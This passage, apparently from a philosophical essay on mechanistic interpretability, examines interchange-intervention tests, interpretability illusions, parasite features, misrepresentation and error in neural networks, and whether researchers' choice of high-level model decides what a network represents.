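| all the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the neuron direction's effect depended on a component that doesn't reach later layers. Swapping all the neurons even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream had a similar effect in all three versions, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

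They expect such illusions to be common. The layer has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction that changed the model's behaviour, and its effect was stronger.

### The reply, and what the dispute is about

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these are simply discoveries about how networks distribute information. (Geiger nevertheless became a co-author of the version of the original paper that appeared at a conference in 2024.)

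They first argue that the test for an illusion also classifies genuine directions as illusory. In the copying network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ is genuine. But part of its direction, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, has no effect on the output, because the contributions through $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancel. Removing that part leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and a swap along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

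This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, since the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expect the discrepancy to grow. Rescaling doesn't fix the test in the copying network, however. Removing the disconnected part of $v$ and rescaling what is left gives exactly the same vector, so $v$ passes too. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions remain after one removes everything that later layers ignore.

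Wu and colleagues also point out that the copying network can be seen as computing $x-x+x$. Its hidden layer can be described by $v$, the direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $h_3$, which contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output. On this description, $v$ is active on every input, but the second direction cancels its contribution. Makelov and colleagues accept that their distinction is artificial in this network, because a suitable rotation gives $v$ the role of $h_3$. They think GPT-2 is different, because the rotation would have to mix a layer's neurons with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs of signals that happen to cancel.

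Wu and colleagues are more dismissive of the experiments. Swaps along the direction in GPT-2's neurons changed only about 4% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right by itself, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. The measure based on log-odds can also show a large effect when behaviour barely changes. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such effects still matter because several components often contribute to the same task, and three that each moved the preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

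The two teams agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the neurons. Requiring high IIA would therefore have prevented the mistake in GPT-2, but it wouldn't exclude $v$ in the copying network, where every swap succeeds.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't require identifying dormant directions. They compare a swap along a learned direction with a swap of the whole state at the same place. The whole-state swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In GPT-2's neurons, swapping along the learned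 direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, while swapping the whole layer increased it by 8%, so the rest of the layer must have had a strong opposite effect.

With its usual training objective, DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most of the places that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside networks, including places where the whole-state swap had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match what the network produces rather than to make the desired answer as likely as possible. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has isolated a variable. An effect no larger than that of the whole-state swap isn't proof either, since in the copying network swapping $v$ or the whole hidden layer gives 5.

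### Parasite features

In these examples, the swap at least transfers information that the network uses somewhere else. *Parasite Features* describes swaps that make one property control unrelated behaviour.

The paper defines a feature as a node in a causal graph. A feature $z$ therefore has an input side, $z=f(x)$, which determines its value on each input, and an output side, $y=g(x,z)$, which determines how that value affects the output. The problem is that one part of the network can match the input side while an unrelated part matches the output side, and a suitable map can make the two parts look like a single node.

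Suppose we add one neuron to a layer of a competent language model. The neuron is 1 when the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose we also choose a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the value along this halfway direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" turns part of the difference in gender into a change in number. The model then outputs "are" instead of "is", as it would if feminine subjects took plural verbs.

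The direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use, unlike the dormant unit in the copying network. It normally responds to the subject's number rather than its gender.

In the general account, a unit vector $d$ is a discriminative direction for a feature if all inputs with the feature lie above some threshold $\delta_d$ along $d$ and all inputs without it lie below $-\delta_d$. A unit vector $s$ is a steering direction for a behaviour if the network produces one kind of output whenever its activations lie above some threshold $\delta_s$ along $s$, and the other kind whenever they lie below $-\delta_s$. An alignment map discovers a parasite feature if it uses $d$ to move activations along $s$ even though $d$ and $s$ are causally independent in the network.

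Invertible linear maps make this easy because they can read along one direction, $r$, and write along another, $w$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w.$$

If $d$ and $s$ are perpendicular, we can choose $r=d$ and $w=d+\lambda s$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the swap steers. Two inputs that differ in the feature are more than $2\delta_d$ apart along $d$, so the swap pushes the activations by more than $2\lambda\delta_d$ along $s$. To be sure of changing the output, this push has to be at least $m+\delta_s$, where $m$ is the furthest that any ordinary activation lies from zero along $s$. Two inputs that agree on the feature may still differ by up to some amount $a$ along $d$. To leave the output alone in those cases, $\lambda a$ must be smaller than $c$, the shortest distance from any ordinary activation to a steering threshold. A suitable $\lambda$ therefore exists whenever

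$$\frac{m+\delta_s}{2\delta_d}<\frac{c}{a}.$$

This requires only that the inputs form tight, well-separated groups along $d$, whether or not the network connects $d$ to $s$. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, which need more widely separated groups because they can't amplify a difference.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated a layer's activations and then applied an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates, and the swap replaced one of those coordinates. In pythia-1b, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 8, and the best of the more flexible maps by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting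 the maps to rotations may not prevent the problem.

The second task was two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The natural algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. An existing benchmark had proposed this variable, but rotations failed to find it, while the more flexible maps appeared to find it.

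Three further results suggest that this success was spurious.

- The researchers placed activations at points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had found, and recorded how the answers changed. Ordinary inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving between them didn't change the answer. Only moving along the other diagonal added or subtracted 10. With genuine number agreement in pythia-1b, by contrast, singular and plural subjects lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
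- The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm for addition uses a carry to change the answer by 3.
- Deleting the two dimensions from the layer lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to only 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

None of these results is conclusive alone. The network might have a backup for whatever the deletion removed, and a method that can create false links to 3 might still find a true link to 10. Together, the results are good evidence that the network doesn't use this variable to add. As the paper acknowledges, it might still compute a carry in some other form, such as a non-linear one.

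The carry is also a better objection to the definition than gender is. An exact match requires the algorithm and the network to agree even without a swap. After "The woman next to the counter", a competent model outputs "is", but an algorithm in which gender controls number outputs "are", so that algorithm fails under any alignment map. The experiment avoided this by training the map to leave the odds unchanged when the two subjects had the same gender. Its result shows that successful steering isn't enough for representation, but the definition already required more than that. Llama adds correctly without a swap, so checking its ordinary answers can't reveal a spurious carry.

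### Stating normal use in causal terms

The obvious fix is to require that the network use the variable in its normal operation. The resulting definition avoids appeal to aboutness only if "normal use" can be defined without semantic terms.

One of the tests for causal independence in *Parasite Features* does seem to appeal to aboutness. It counts two directions as independent at the level of the data if they concern "conceptually distinct and causally unrelated features", such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should process separately. Applying this test requires knowing what the directions stand for and what a competent speaker would do. The other test avoids semantic terms and checks whether moving along the discriminative direction changes where the steering direction's boundary lies. *Parasite Features* treats the conditions as sufficient in general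 but not necessary, so a pair of directions that fails them might still be independent.

Another option is to reject any swap that produces activations unlike those the network has on ordinary inputs, but this may miss a parasite feature. The feature can use a steering direction that is active on other inputs, so the swap may put the network into a state it is often in. For swaps that do produce unusual activations, *Parasite Features* cites work by Satchel Grant and colleagues, who distinguish harmless departures, which affect only what later layers don't use, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

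The statistical rule can also reject too much. In the copying network, it rejects swapping $h_3$, the unit the network uses, because the swap produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. Restricting each variable to values that occur doesn't help either, because the value along $v$ does occur on the source input, and only its combination with the other activations is new. Wu and colleagues add that activation patterns alone can't support strong causal claims, a limitation that also applies to probes.

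A more promising approach is to require several causal results in addition to successful swaps. For example, the effect should persist when researchers remove whatever can't affect later layers, it shouldn't exceed the effect of swapping the whole state, and deleting the direction should damage the behaviour. We can also check whether the states that inputs normally produce lie in the regions that lead to the corresponding outputs. All these tests can be stated in terms of activations, interventions and outputs. The case against the carry variable relies on this kind of evidence and doesn't require a theory of what the activations mean.

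So interchange results alone don't settle whether a network uses a variable, though a larger set of experiments often can. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the gap between such results and a causal conclusion as an undisclosed identification assumption, a condition that must hold before the conclusion follows from the data. For swaps, one such assumption is "pathway exclusivity", which requires that the intervention not activate dormant parallel circuits. A high IIA doesn't establish this, because a swap that works through a dormant circuit can also score highly.

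Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so in part. The other two, including one by Makelov and colleagues, distinguished them clearly, and both were critiques of methods. One person coded this small, hand-picked sample. A second audit, with two coders, also reported no such section in any of thirty papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the full papers. They also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The logical point doesn't depend on these counts, and Lin and Liu ask only that researchers state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain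 what would change if it failed.

A researcher who follows this advice still has choices to make, including which inputs and swaps to count as normal. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a fidelity score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. If each variable has a 10% chance of being included in a swap, the score measures fidelity under mild disturbance. At 50%, the disturbance is much harsher, and the same network can score differently. Running more swaps reduces the sampling error but doesn't settle which distributions to use. By the simplest bound that Asiaee gives, about 18,400 swaps are enough to estimate an average to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

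The other choice is how to divide the network into parts. Whether $v$ is dormant or cancelled depends on the axes that researchers use to describe the layer. Makelov and colleagues can say that GPT-2 doesn't normally use a direction in its layer 8 neurons only if they treat those neurons and the residual stream as separate parts. For the residual stream, they also had to decide which later components mattered, because every direction in it can affect at least one of them. They chose three attention heads that earlier work had found to read the signal. These choices are reasonable and based on the network's wiring, and two researchers who make them will get the same results whatever they think the activations mean. But if a definition lets researchers choose any axes within a layer, it needs some reason to forbid them from redrawing the boundaries between the network's parts.

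## How an aligned state can be wrong

The third premise of the argument against aboutness is that a state's causal role explains everything that saying it "represents $X$" would explain. Errors are the hardest test of this premise, because an alignment seems to give the value that a state had but not the value it should have had.

### A network with a blind spot

If we cut the two connections into $h_3$ in the hand-built equality network, that unit no longer responds when the second pair is (1,0) and is always 0. The network then responds to (1,0) as it does to a matching pair. On the input (1,1,1,0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is $C=0$. But $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 0, so the output is 0, which translates to $C=1$.

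Four of the 16 inputs have (1,0) as their second pair, and the network gets all four wrong. The equality circuit $H$ therefore matches 12 of the 16 outputs. A swap of $B_1$ fails whenever the base has (1,0) as its second pair, and a swap of $B_2$ fails whenever the source does. In each case, 64 of the 256 swaps fail, so the IIA is 75%.

Now let $H^*$ be a revised circuit with one function changed:

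$$B_2^*=[A_3\ge A_4].$$

| Second pair | $B_2$ | $B_2^*$ | $(h_3,h_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | (0,1) |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | (0,0) |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | (0,0) |

The revised circuit matches every output and every swap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a network of this kind, which the equality circuit matches almost perfectly. On the paper's theory, the network implements the revised circuit and, strictly speaking, does not implement the equality circuit, even though it is natural to say that the network misrepresents an unequal pair as equal.

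This happens with any exact match. An exact match has to hold on ordinary runs as well as on swaps, so for every input $s$ in the task,

$$\pi_X(\text{the values of }\Pi_X\text{ on }s)=X(s).$$

The state always has the value that the high-level model gives it, unless someone intervenes. Geiger, Harding and Icard made $B_2$ "misrepresent" two smiling faces by setting the variable by hand. Some exact model is always available, because at worst we can use the network as a model of itself. So if we judge models by fit alone, no network is ever in error. If we call the state on (1,0) a misrepresentation, we are preferring the less accurate model, and we need a reason to do so.

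### The disjunction problem again

The value $B_2^*=1$ corresponds to "the same, or (1,0)", a disjunction like Fodor's "dog or horse in poor light". *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) quotes Dretske's remark that without a determinate function, we can "always exonerate" a system by changing what it is supposed to indicate. Replacing $H$ with $H^*$ exonerates the system in this way.

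The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes how this problem affects interpretability. Suppose an image-denoising network has an activation vector for horses, and a picture of a cow at night activates it. Researchers looking for a vector that is active only when there is a horse will reject this one or conclude that it has several meanings. But the vector may represent only horses, and the network may have mistaken the cow for one.

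One reply is that correlation allows for error if we don't require it to be perfect. Sober, Shapiro and Roche point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with, the belief can be false. This works for the damaged network. If all inputs are equally likely, the second pair match half the time, but two thirds of the time when the block is in the state (0,0). So the state can mean "same" and be false in the remaining third of cases. But it is also positively correlated with "the same, or (1,0)", which is true of 75% of inputs and of every input that produces the state, so we still have to choose between the two contents. Sober and colleagues address this choice for organisms, describing circumstances in which natural selection favours a belief with the content $X$ over one with the content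 "$X$ or $Y$".

Buckner raises a dilemma for Dretske that also applies to causal abstraction. In Dretske's early theory, a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly during learning, so it can be wrong only in a new environment, but real learners also make mistakes during learning. Requiring less than perfect correlation allows for those mistakes, but then the same state indicates many things to different degrees. When a bird learns to peck at flies, the state that controls the pecking might indicate "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck".

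Requiring an exact match on a task $D$ resembles the strict theory, because it allows errors only on inputs outside $D$. Requiring only a certain IIA, such as 75%, resembles the relaxed theory. Under that threshold, the block in the damaged network can represent $B_2$ and sometimes be wrong, but $B_2^*$ also passes.

### What a score below 100% can mean

An IIA of 75% doesn't by itself show that a network makes mistakes, because the alignment may be poor or the researcher may have the wrong algorithm. The undamaged network answers every input correctly, but matching $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone gave an IIA of 69%. The trained equality network also made no mistakes, but its first-layer IIA was below 100% when the blocks were too small.

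We can rule out a poor alignment for the damaged network, because the second pairs (1,0) and (1,1) now produce identical activations throughout the first hidden layer, and no re-description of that layer can separate them. But no experiment can decide whether the network is in error or the hypothesis is wrong, because the same network can be described as computing $[A_3=A_4]$ badly or $[A_3\ge A_4]$ well. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the theory extends to approximate abstraction, and they see this as raising a familiar question in the philosophy of science about when an approximation explains better than a more accurate account.

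Even if we assume that the network should compute equality, its mistake could be of two kinds. If we instead restore the connections into $h_3$ and cut the ones leading out of it, the pair (1,0) produces the activations (1,0), so a probe could read off without error whether the second pair match. But $h_3$ no longer affects later layers, and every output and the result of every swap stay the same as before. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, where a state holds the right information but the rest of the system handles it wrongly. The IIA is 75% in both networks, so a researcher needs the probe to tell them apart.

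### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

Perhaps a definition of representation doesn't have to account for error. *Representation in large language models* leaves the requirement out and supports this with two examples. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. Someone whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do fine if they stay on the highways. In both cases, the outcome depends on how the person uses the map as well as on its accuracy.

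If we accept this, the damaged network poses no problem. Any amount above zero meets Yetman's condition on information, and the block carries 0.31 bits about whether the second pair match and 0.81 bits about $B_2^*$. The block could therefore represent both features, so we don't have to choose between them.

In these examples, however, Yetman assumes that the second map is wrong about most of Toronto. He can do this because he is not trying to avoid contents. A definition based on alignment has no such standard. Researchers could use only $H^*$, which predicts all the failures, without losing any prediction or edit. They would lose only the ability to say that the outputs it predicts for (1,0) are failures.

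### Simplicity

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the equality circuit may be the better explanation because it is simpler. People and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so a simple algorithm is a good guess at what a network will do on untested inputs. Description length is defined mathematically, so this reason for preferring the circuit doesn't rely on aboutness. It also applies to both trained and hand-built networks.

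It doesn't clearly favour $H$ here, though. The circuits differ only in whether one function contains $=$ or $\ge$. $H$ is shorter in one respect, because it uses the same function three times, but a single threshold unit can compute $[A_3\ge A_4]$ and can't compute equality. So which circuit is simpler depends on the language we describe it in. $H^*$ also predicts better on new inputs. Given (0,0,5,3), the damaged network outputs that both pairs show the same relation, as $H^*$ predicts and $H$ doesn't.

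Simplicity does better when the exceptions are rare and irregular. If a network computed equality on a million inputs and failed on three unrelated ones, a revised model would have to list the three, and most of us would prefer the plain equality circuit. This can explain why we keep a model that has exceptions, but not why the exceptions count as mistakes by the network. As Buckner observes, if an electron failed to attract a positively charged particle, physicists would doubt their theory rather than conclude that the electron had made a mistake.

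### A tendency towards correction

We might attribute the error to the network if something were already pushing it towards the equality circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this possibility and cite Buckner, who holds that a representation's content is the property it would probably come to indicate better if learning revised it through properly functioning error-correction.

Buckner's example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past responses fit "cat or tiger" as well as "cat". But like other children, she would soon learn the difference, which is why Buckner can say that she meant "cat" and was mistaken. Fodor noted that frogs, by contrast, will go on snapping at pellets forever, while people who swat at something that only looks like a fly can discover their mistake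 and stop. Buckner concludes that animals that can't revise their responses lack this kind of content, though they may have simpler kinds.

The theory has to explain how a learner detects an error without already knowing the content. Buckner concedes that the theory would be viciously circular if an outside oracle told the learner on each trial whether the content was present. His learners instead compare what they predicted with what they then perceive. An animal that mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking, hears none, and adjusts.

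The equality network falls between these cases. Researchers supply its labels, but the labels only show whether the final answer is right and don't apply to the block. A language model that learns to predict text is closer to Buckner's learner, since it compares its prediction with the next word. However, it learns to match text that people write, including sentences in which a writer chose "are" because of a nearby plural noun. Correction would therefore not always lead it towards the subject's number.

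Most networks also stop learning, since researchers freeze the weights before they run DAS. A frozen network is in the frog's position unless we ask what further training *would* do. For the damaged network, the answer depends on a software convention. If the weights into $h_3$ are exactly zero, its input is 0, the corner of the ReLU function, where most programs set the slope to 0. Gradient descent then never changes those weights, so any repair has to come through other units, and it might fail. With slightly different weights, $h_3$ might recover. These facts don't depend on anyone's interpretation, but it would be strange if they determined whether the block means "same".

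Buckner's definition also relies on aboutness. The perceptual states that reveal a prediction error already have simpler contents, and "properly functioning" still has to be explained, usually by a history of selection.

### What training selected

Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, tie content to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that stops still has that function, so it can malfunction. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives Ruth Millikan's explanation of why pumping is the heart's function. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood. Those hearts also thumped, but that isn't why they spread, so thumping isn't their function. The dialogue applies this to networks. If training optimised a vector to be active when horses are present, the vector represents horses even when a cow activates it, and researchers would have to study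 training to find out what it represents.

This gives a reason to prefer $B_2$, at least in some cases. Suppose training on all 16 inputs, with the right labels, had produced a network with the same blind spot. The block's response to matching pairs would have lowered the loss, and its response to (1,0) would have raised it. So training would have kept the block because of its connection with equality, and the response to (1,0) would have survived as a by-product. The revised circuit fits what the block does, but it explains less well why the block is there.

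The argument fails if the training data never included (1,0), because the two rules agree on the other three pairs, just as expressions and pixels coincided in the two image files. This gap is serious because networks often make mistakes on inputs that differ from their training data.

People choose the loss function, and what follows from that is less clear. The loss is a formula that compares outputs with labels, and for this task a short program can generate the labels, so we can describe the whole process without semantic terms. Two researchers who look up the formula and the data will agree on what training reduced, whatever they think the network is for. But they will have used facts about the network's history that no swap can reveal. If human judges supply the labels, a description without semantic terms also leaves out why they chose them. A defender of teleosemantics can accept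 all this, since the aim is to explain aboutness in natural terms. Whether function itself can be explained in those terms is still disputed, as the dialogue acknowledges.

The appeal to history has a well-known problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate's states have no history, so on the classical theories they have no content. Landau and Keren explain that, for Nicholas Shea, the duplicate has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with its surroundings, as feedback stabilises some of its behaviour. On Shea's view, functions can come from learning or design as well as evolution, so the hand-built network could get a function from the people who wrote its weights.

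Success is also hard to define for language models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines theories on which a state represents something because its structure mirrors that thing, as a map mirrors a city. Such correspondences are everywhere, so most of these theories add that the system's use of the correspondence must explain its success at a task. A model that handles only text doesn't seem to perform the right kind of task for its states to represent anything beyond text. Williams thinks it might perform such a task, but warns that a match with one structure can be a side effect of a match with another that explains the behaviour more directly.

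A commenter on the dialogue proposes to drop functions and define error as bad prediction. Taking a cow for a horse at night is a mistake if it leads someone to expect a horse when the light comes on. If they expect either animal with equal probability, their state may just mean "horse or cow at night". This definition suits language models, because we can score their predictions against text. But it also implies that a model can produce ungrammatical text without making a mistake. If writers follow "The key to the cabinets" with "are" 5% of the time, a model that gives "are" a probability of 5% has made no mistake, and an occasional "are" in its output isn't evidence of one.

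### The task as the researcher understands it

Researchers usually judge that a network is wrong by comparing what it does with what they want it to do. In the face example from Baker and colleagues, the brain region makes errors only if we assume its task is to find people. Without that assumption, it represents "a face or something face-like" and is never wrong.

Baker and colleagues describe a second way to introduce errors, which is to assume that the system can use information only in a certain format. Two classes of activity patterns can be distinct even when no straight line separates them. If the system can use only what a linear decoder reads, even the best such decoder will make mistakes on these classes, and the mistakes may count as misrepresentations. For example, in the second pair of the equality task, no line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0). A line can get at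 most three of the four right, and the rule $[A_3\ge A_4]$ does so, getting only (1,0) wrong. The linear format makes some error unavoidable, but (1,0) counts as a mistake only because we wanted the decoder to separate equal from unequal pairs, so the standard of error still comes from a task.

A task needn't involve aboutness, since we can write it as a table $T$ that lists an output for each of the 16 inputs. Given such a table, we can use interventions to explain much of why a network fails. On (1,1,1,0), the damaged network gives the right answer if we swap in the second block's activations from an input whose second pair is (0,1). But swapping in the first block's activations from an input whose first two values differ also corrects the answer, so we can't tell from one corrected answer which block was at fault.

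The network's wiring justifies saying that it fails because the second block has the wrong value. The first block depends only on the first pair, and for each first pair the network is right about three of the four second pairs, so any change in how that block responds would create new errors. A later layer couldn't fix the errors either, because it receives the same activations for (1,0) as for (1,1). Only a change in how the second block responds to its inputs can make the network match $T$. Once we have $T$, every step in this argument is causal or mathematical.

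So the third premise is mostly right about causal role, but causal role doesn't supply the table. A researcher who adopts the outputs of $H^*$ as the table will find no errors in the same network. The two researchers won't contradict each other if each says "wrong relative to $T$" and names the table, but then neither can say simply that the network has the second pair wrong. For subject-verb agreement, the table comes from English grammar, and it lists "is" after "The key to the cabinets" because of how people use the language.

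## Whether the researcher's choice of model decides what is represented

In an interchange test, the researcher supplies the high-level model as well as the table of right answers. The definition requires only *some* model with a variable $X$, and networks don't come with a list of candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. In practice, they test the ones people have thought of and can understand.

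A claim of representation could depend on the researcher in several ways. First, someone has to think of the hypothesis before anyone can test it, but that is true of every scientific claim, and it doesn't make the structure of DNA depend on Watson and Crick. Second, the researcher's interests might pick out one true description from among several, just as drivers want a road map of a valley and miners want a geological map, though both maps can be accurate. Third, the researcher's interpretation might *make* the claim true, as the notice at the Australian club makes a wet rock mean rain.

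The network gets its aboutness from the researcher only if the researcher's interpretation makes the claim about what it represents true. That would violate the requirement that two researchers with different interpretations in mind reach the same verdict on the same network. The requirement can still be met if a researcher has to think of the hypothesis or prefers one true description to another.

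### The relocation argument

The suspicion that interpretation makes such claims true has a well-known source in the philosopher John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle argued that computation is observer-relative, meaning that nothing computes except relative to someone who treats it as computing. His best-known example is a wall with so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word-processing program. He thought stricter causal requirements might exclude the wall, but his deeper objection was that physics contains no 0s and 1s, so someone has to assign them.

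Applied to causal abstraction, this suggests an argument that the definition only moves aboutness to a new place:

1. A block represents $X$ only relative to a high-level model that contains $X$.
2. Many different high-level models fit the same network equally well.
3. Nothing in the network favours one of these models over the others.
4. So whoever says what the network represents has chosen the model, and has thereby chosen the contents.
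5. Researchers choose models whose variables mean something to them.
6. So the aboutness that the definition left out comes back through the choice of model.

Searle's deeper objection has some force here. The labels 0 and 1 for the values of $B_1$ are arbitrary, as the relabelled circuit showed, but the way the values group activations isn't. In the first block of the hand-built equality network, the later layers respond the same way to (1,0) and (0,1) but differently to (0,0), whatever anyone calls these groups. If someone grouped (1,0) with (0,0) instead, the interchange test would fail.

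The argument therefore depends on how many models really fit one network, and on the step from choosing a model to choosing the contents.

### How many models fit one network

Without its −0.99 terms, which binary inputs don't require, the equality network matches a second circuit as well as the original one. One unit in its second hidden layer, $g_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1-d_2)$, is above zero only when the first pair differ and the second pair match. The unit $g_2$ is above zero only when the reverse holds. So let

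$$G_1=[\text{only the first pair differ}],\qquad G_2=[\text{only the second pair differ}],$$
$$C=[G_1=0\text{ and }G_2=0].$$

If we match $G_1$ to $g_1$ and $G_2$ to $g_2$, every swap succeeds. One researcher can report that the network compares each pair and then compares the results, and another can report that it looks for a single mismatched pair. Both are right, because a larger circuit that contains $B_1$, $B_2$, $G_1$ and $G_2$ also matches the network.

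Méloux and colleagues looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, for example "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

Starting from the algorithm, they took a formula for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could correspond to each intermediate gate. They counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could in principle follow, and tested two. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with a total of 159 mappings from gates to groups of neurons.

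They deleted neurons and connections from the network to look for parts that could still compute XOR on their own, and found 85. Then they tried to read each neuron in a part as a logic gate, and found about 536 consistent readings per part on average, or 45,543 in total. A neuron can have more than one reading because the reading depends on which values we count as "on". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. The rest of the circuit sometimes rules out one of these readings, but not always.

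Larger networks had more perfect matches between algorithm and network. The median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five (excluding networks with no match). Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. It is unknown whether any of this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues' only larger example is a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that each did the job of the whole, but they could not search the rest of the network.

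The 45,543 readings are weak evidence against the definition, because they come from parts running alone and no interchange test supports them. The 159 matches are stronger evidence, but Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible whenever they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, the two circuits for the equality network are incompatible, although both are correct and one larger circuit includes them both. An exact abstraction is a set of true statements about what a network would do under interventions. True statements can't contradict each other, so two researchers with different exact abstractions disagree only if each also claims that theirs is the only algorithm.

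*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of this multiplicity to overdetermination, in which a network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour on their own. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always settle the choice. In the paper's minimal example, the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so any rule that treats them alike can't choose between them. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks.

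Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit in the network, and point out that every circuit is therefore an interpretation of itself. This "trivial interpretation" isn't useful, but many other interpretations may fall between it and the simplest model in level of detail. So we can't expect a unique interpretation until someone chooses a level.

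Sun and Toneva then ask whether two networks follow the same algorithm, a question they can answer without describing the algorithm. They create variants of each network by altering the parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, so the variants keep the same algorithm. If the two networks share an algorithm, the activations of one should resemble those of its own variants no more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the networks can't be told apart by these resemblances and 0 if they always can.

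To check the method, they wrote six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. For language models completing sentences about Mary and John, the average score was 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies of the circuits.

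The score is computed without reference to the algorithm, which is a good reason to think that researchers don't make models share an algorithm by proposing it. Researchers still made choices, such as comparing activations by linear maps and relying on earlier work to decide which parts of the language models don't matter. The method also doesn't identify the shared algorithm, let alone what its variables are about.

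### Whether choosing a question chooses the answer

So the second premise of the relocation argument is true of small networks and plausible for large ones. But the definition requires only that *some* model fit, so if two models fit, the network represents the variables of both. A researcher who reports $B_1$ rather than $G_1$ is only choosing which of two true claims to report. That isn't enough to support the relocation argument, which claims that the researcher chooses what the network represents.

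The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation is behind much of this work, accepts that investigators' interests affect which variables they study. But he holds that once the variables are chosen, whether changing one would change another is a matter of fact. He also argues that some choices of variables suit causal inquiry better than others, for example because one can set each variable without setting the rest. Constructive abstraction has a requirement of this kind, since each high-level variable needs its own block of low-level variables.

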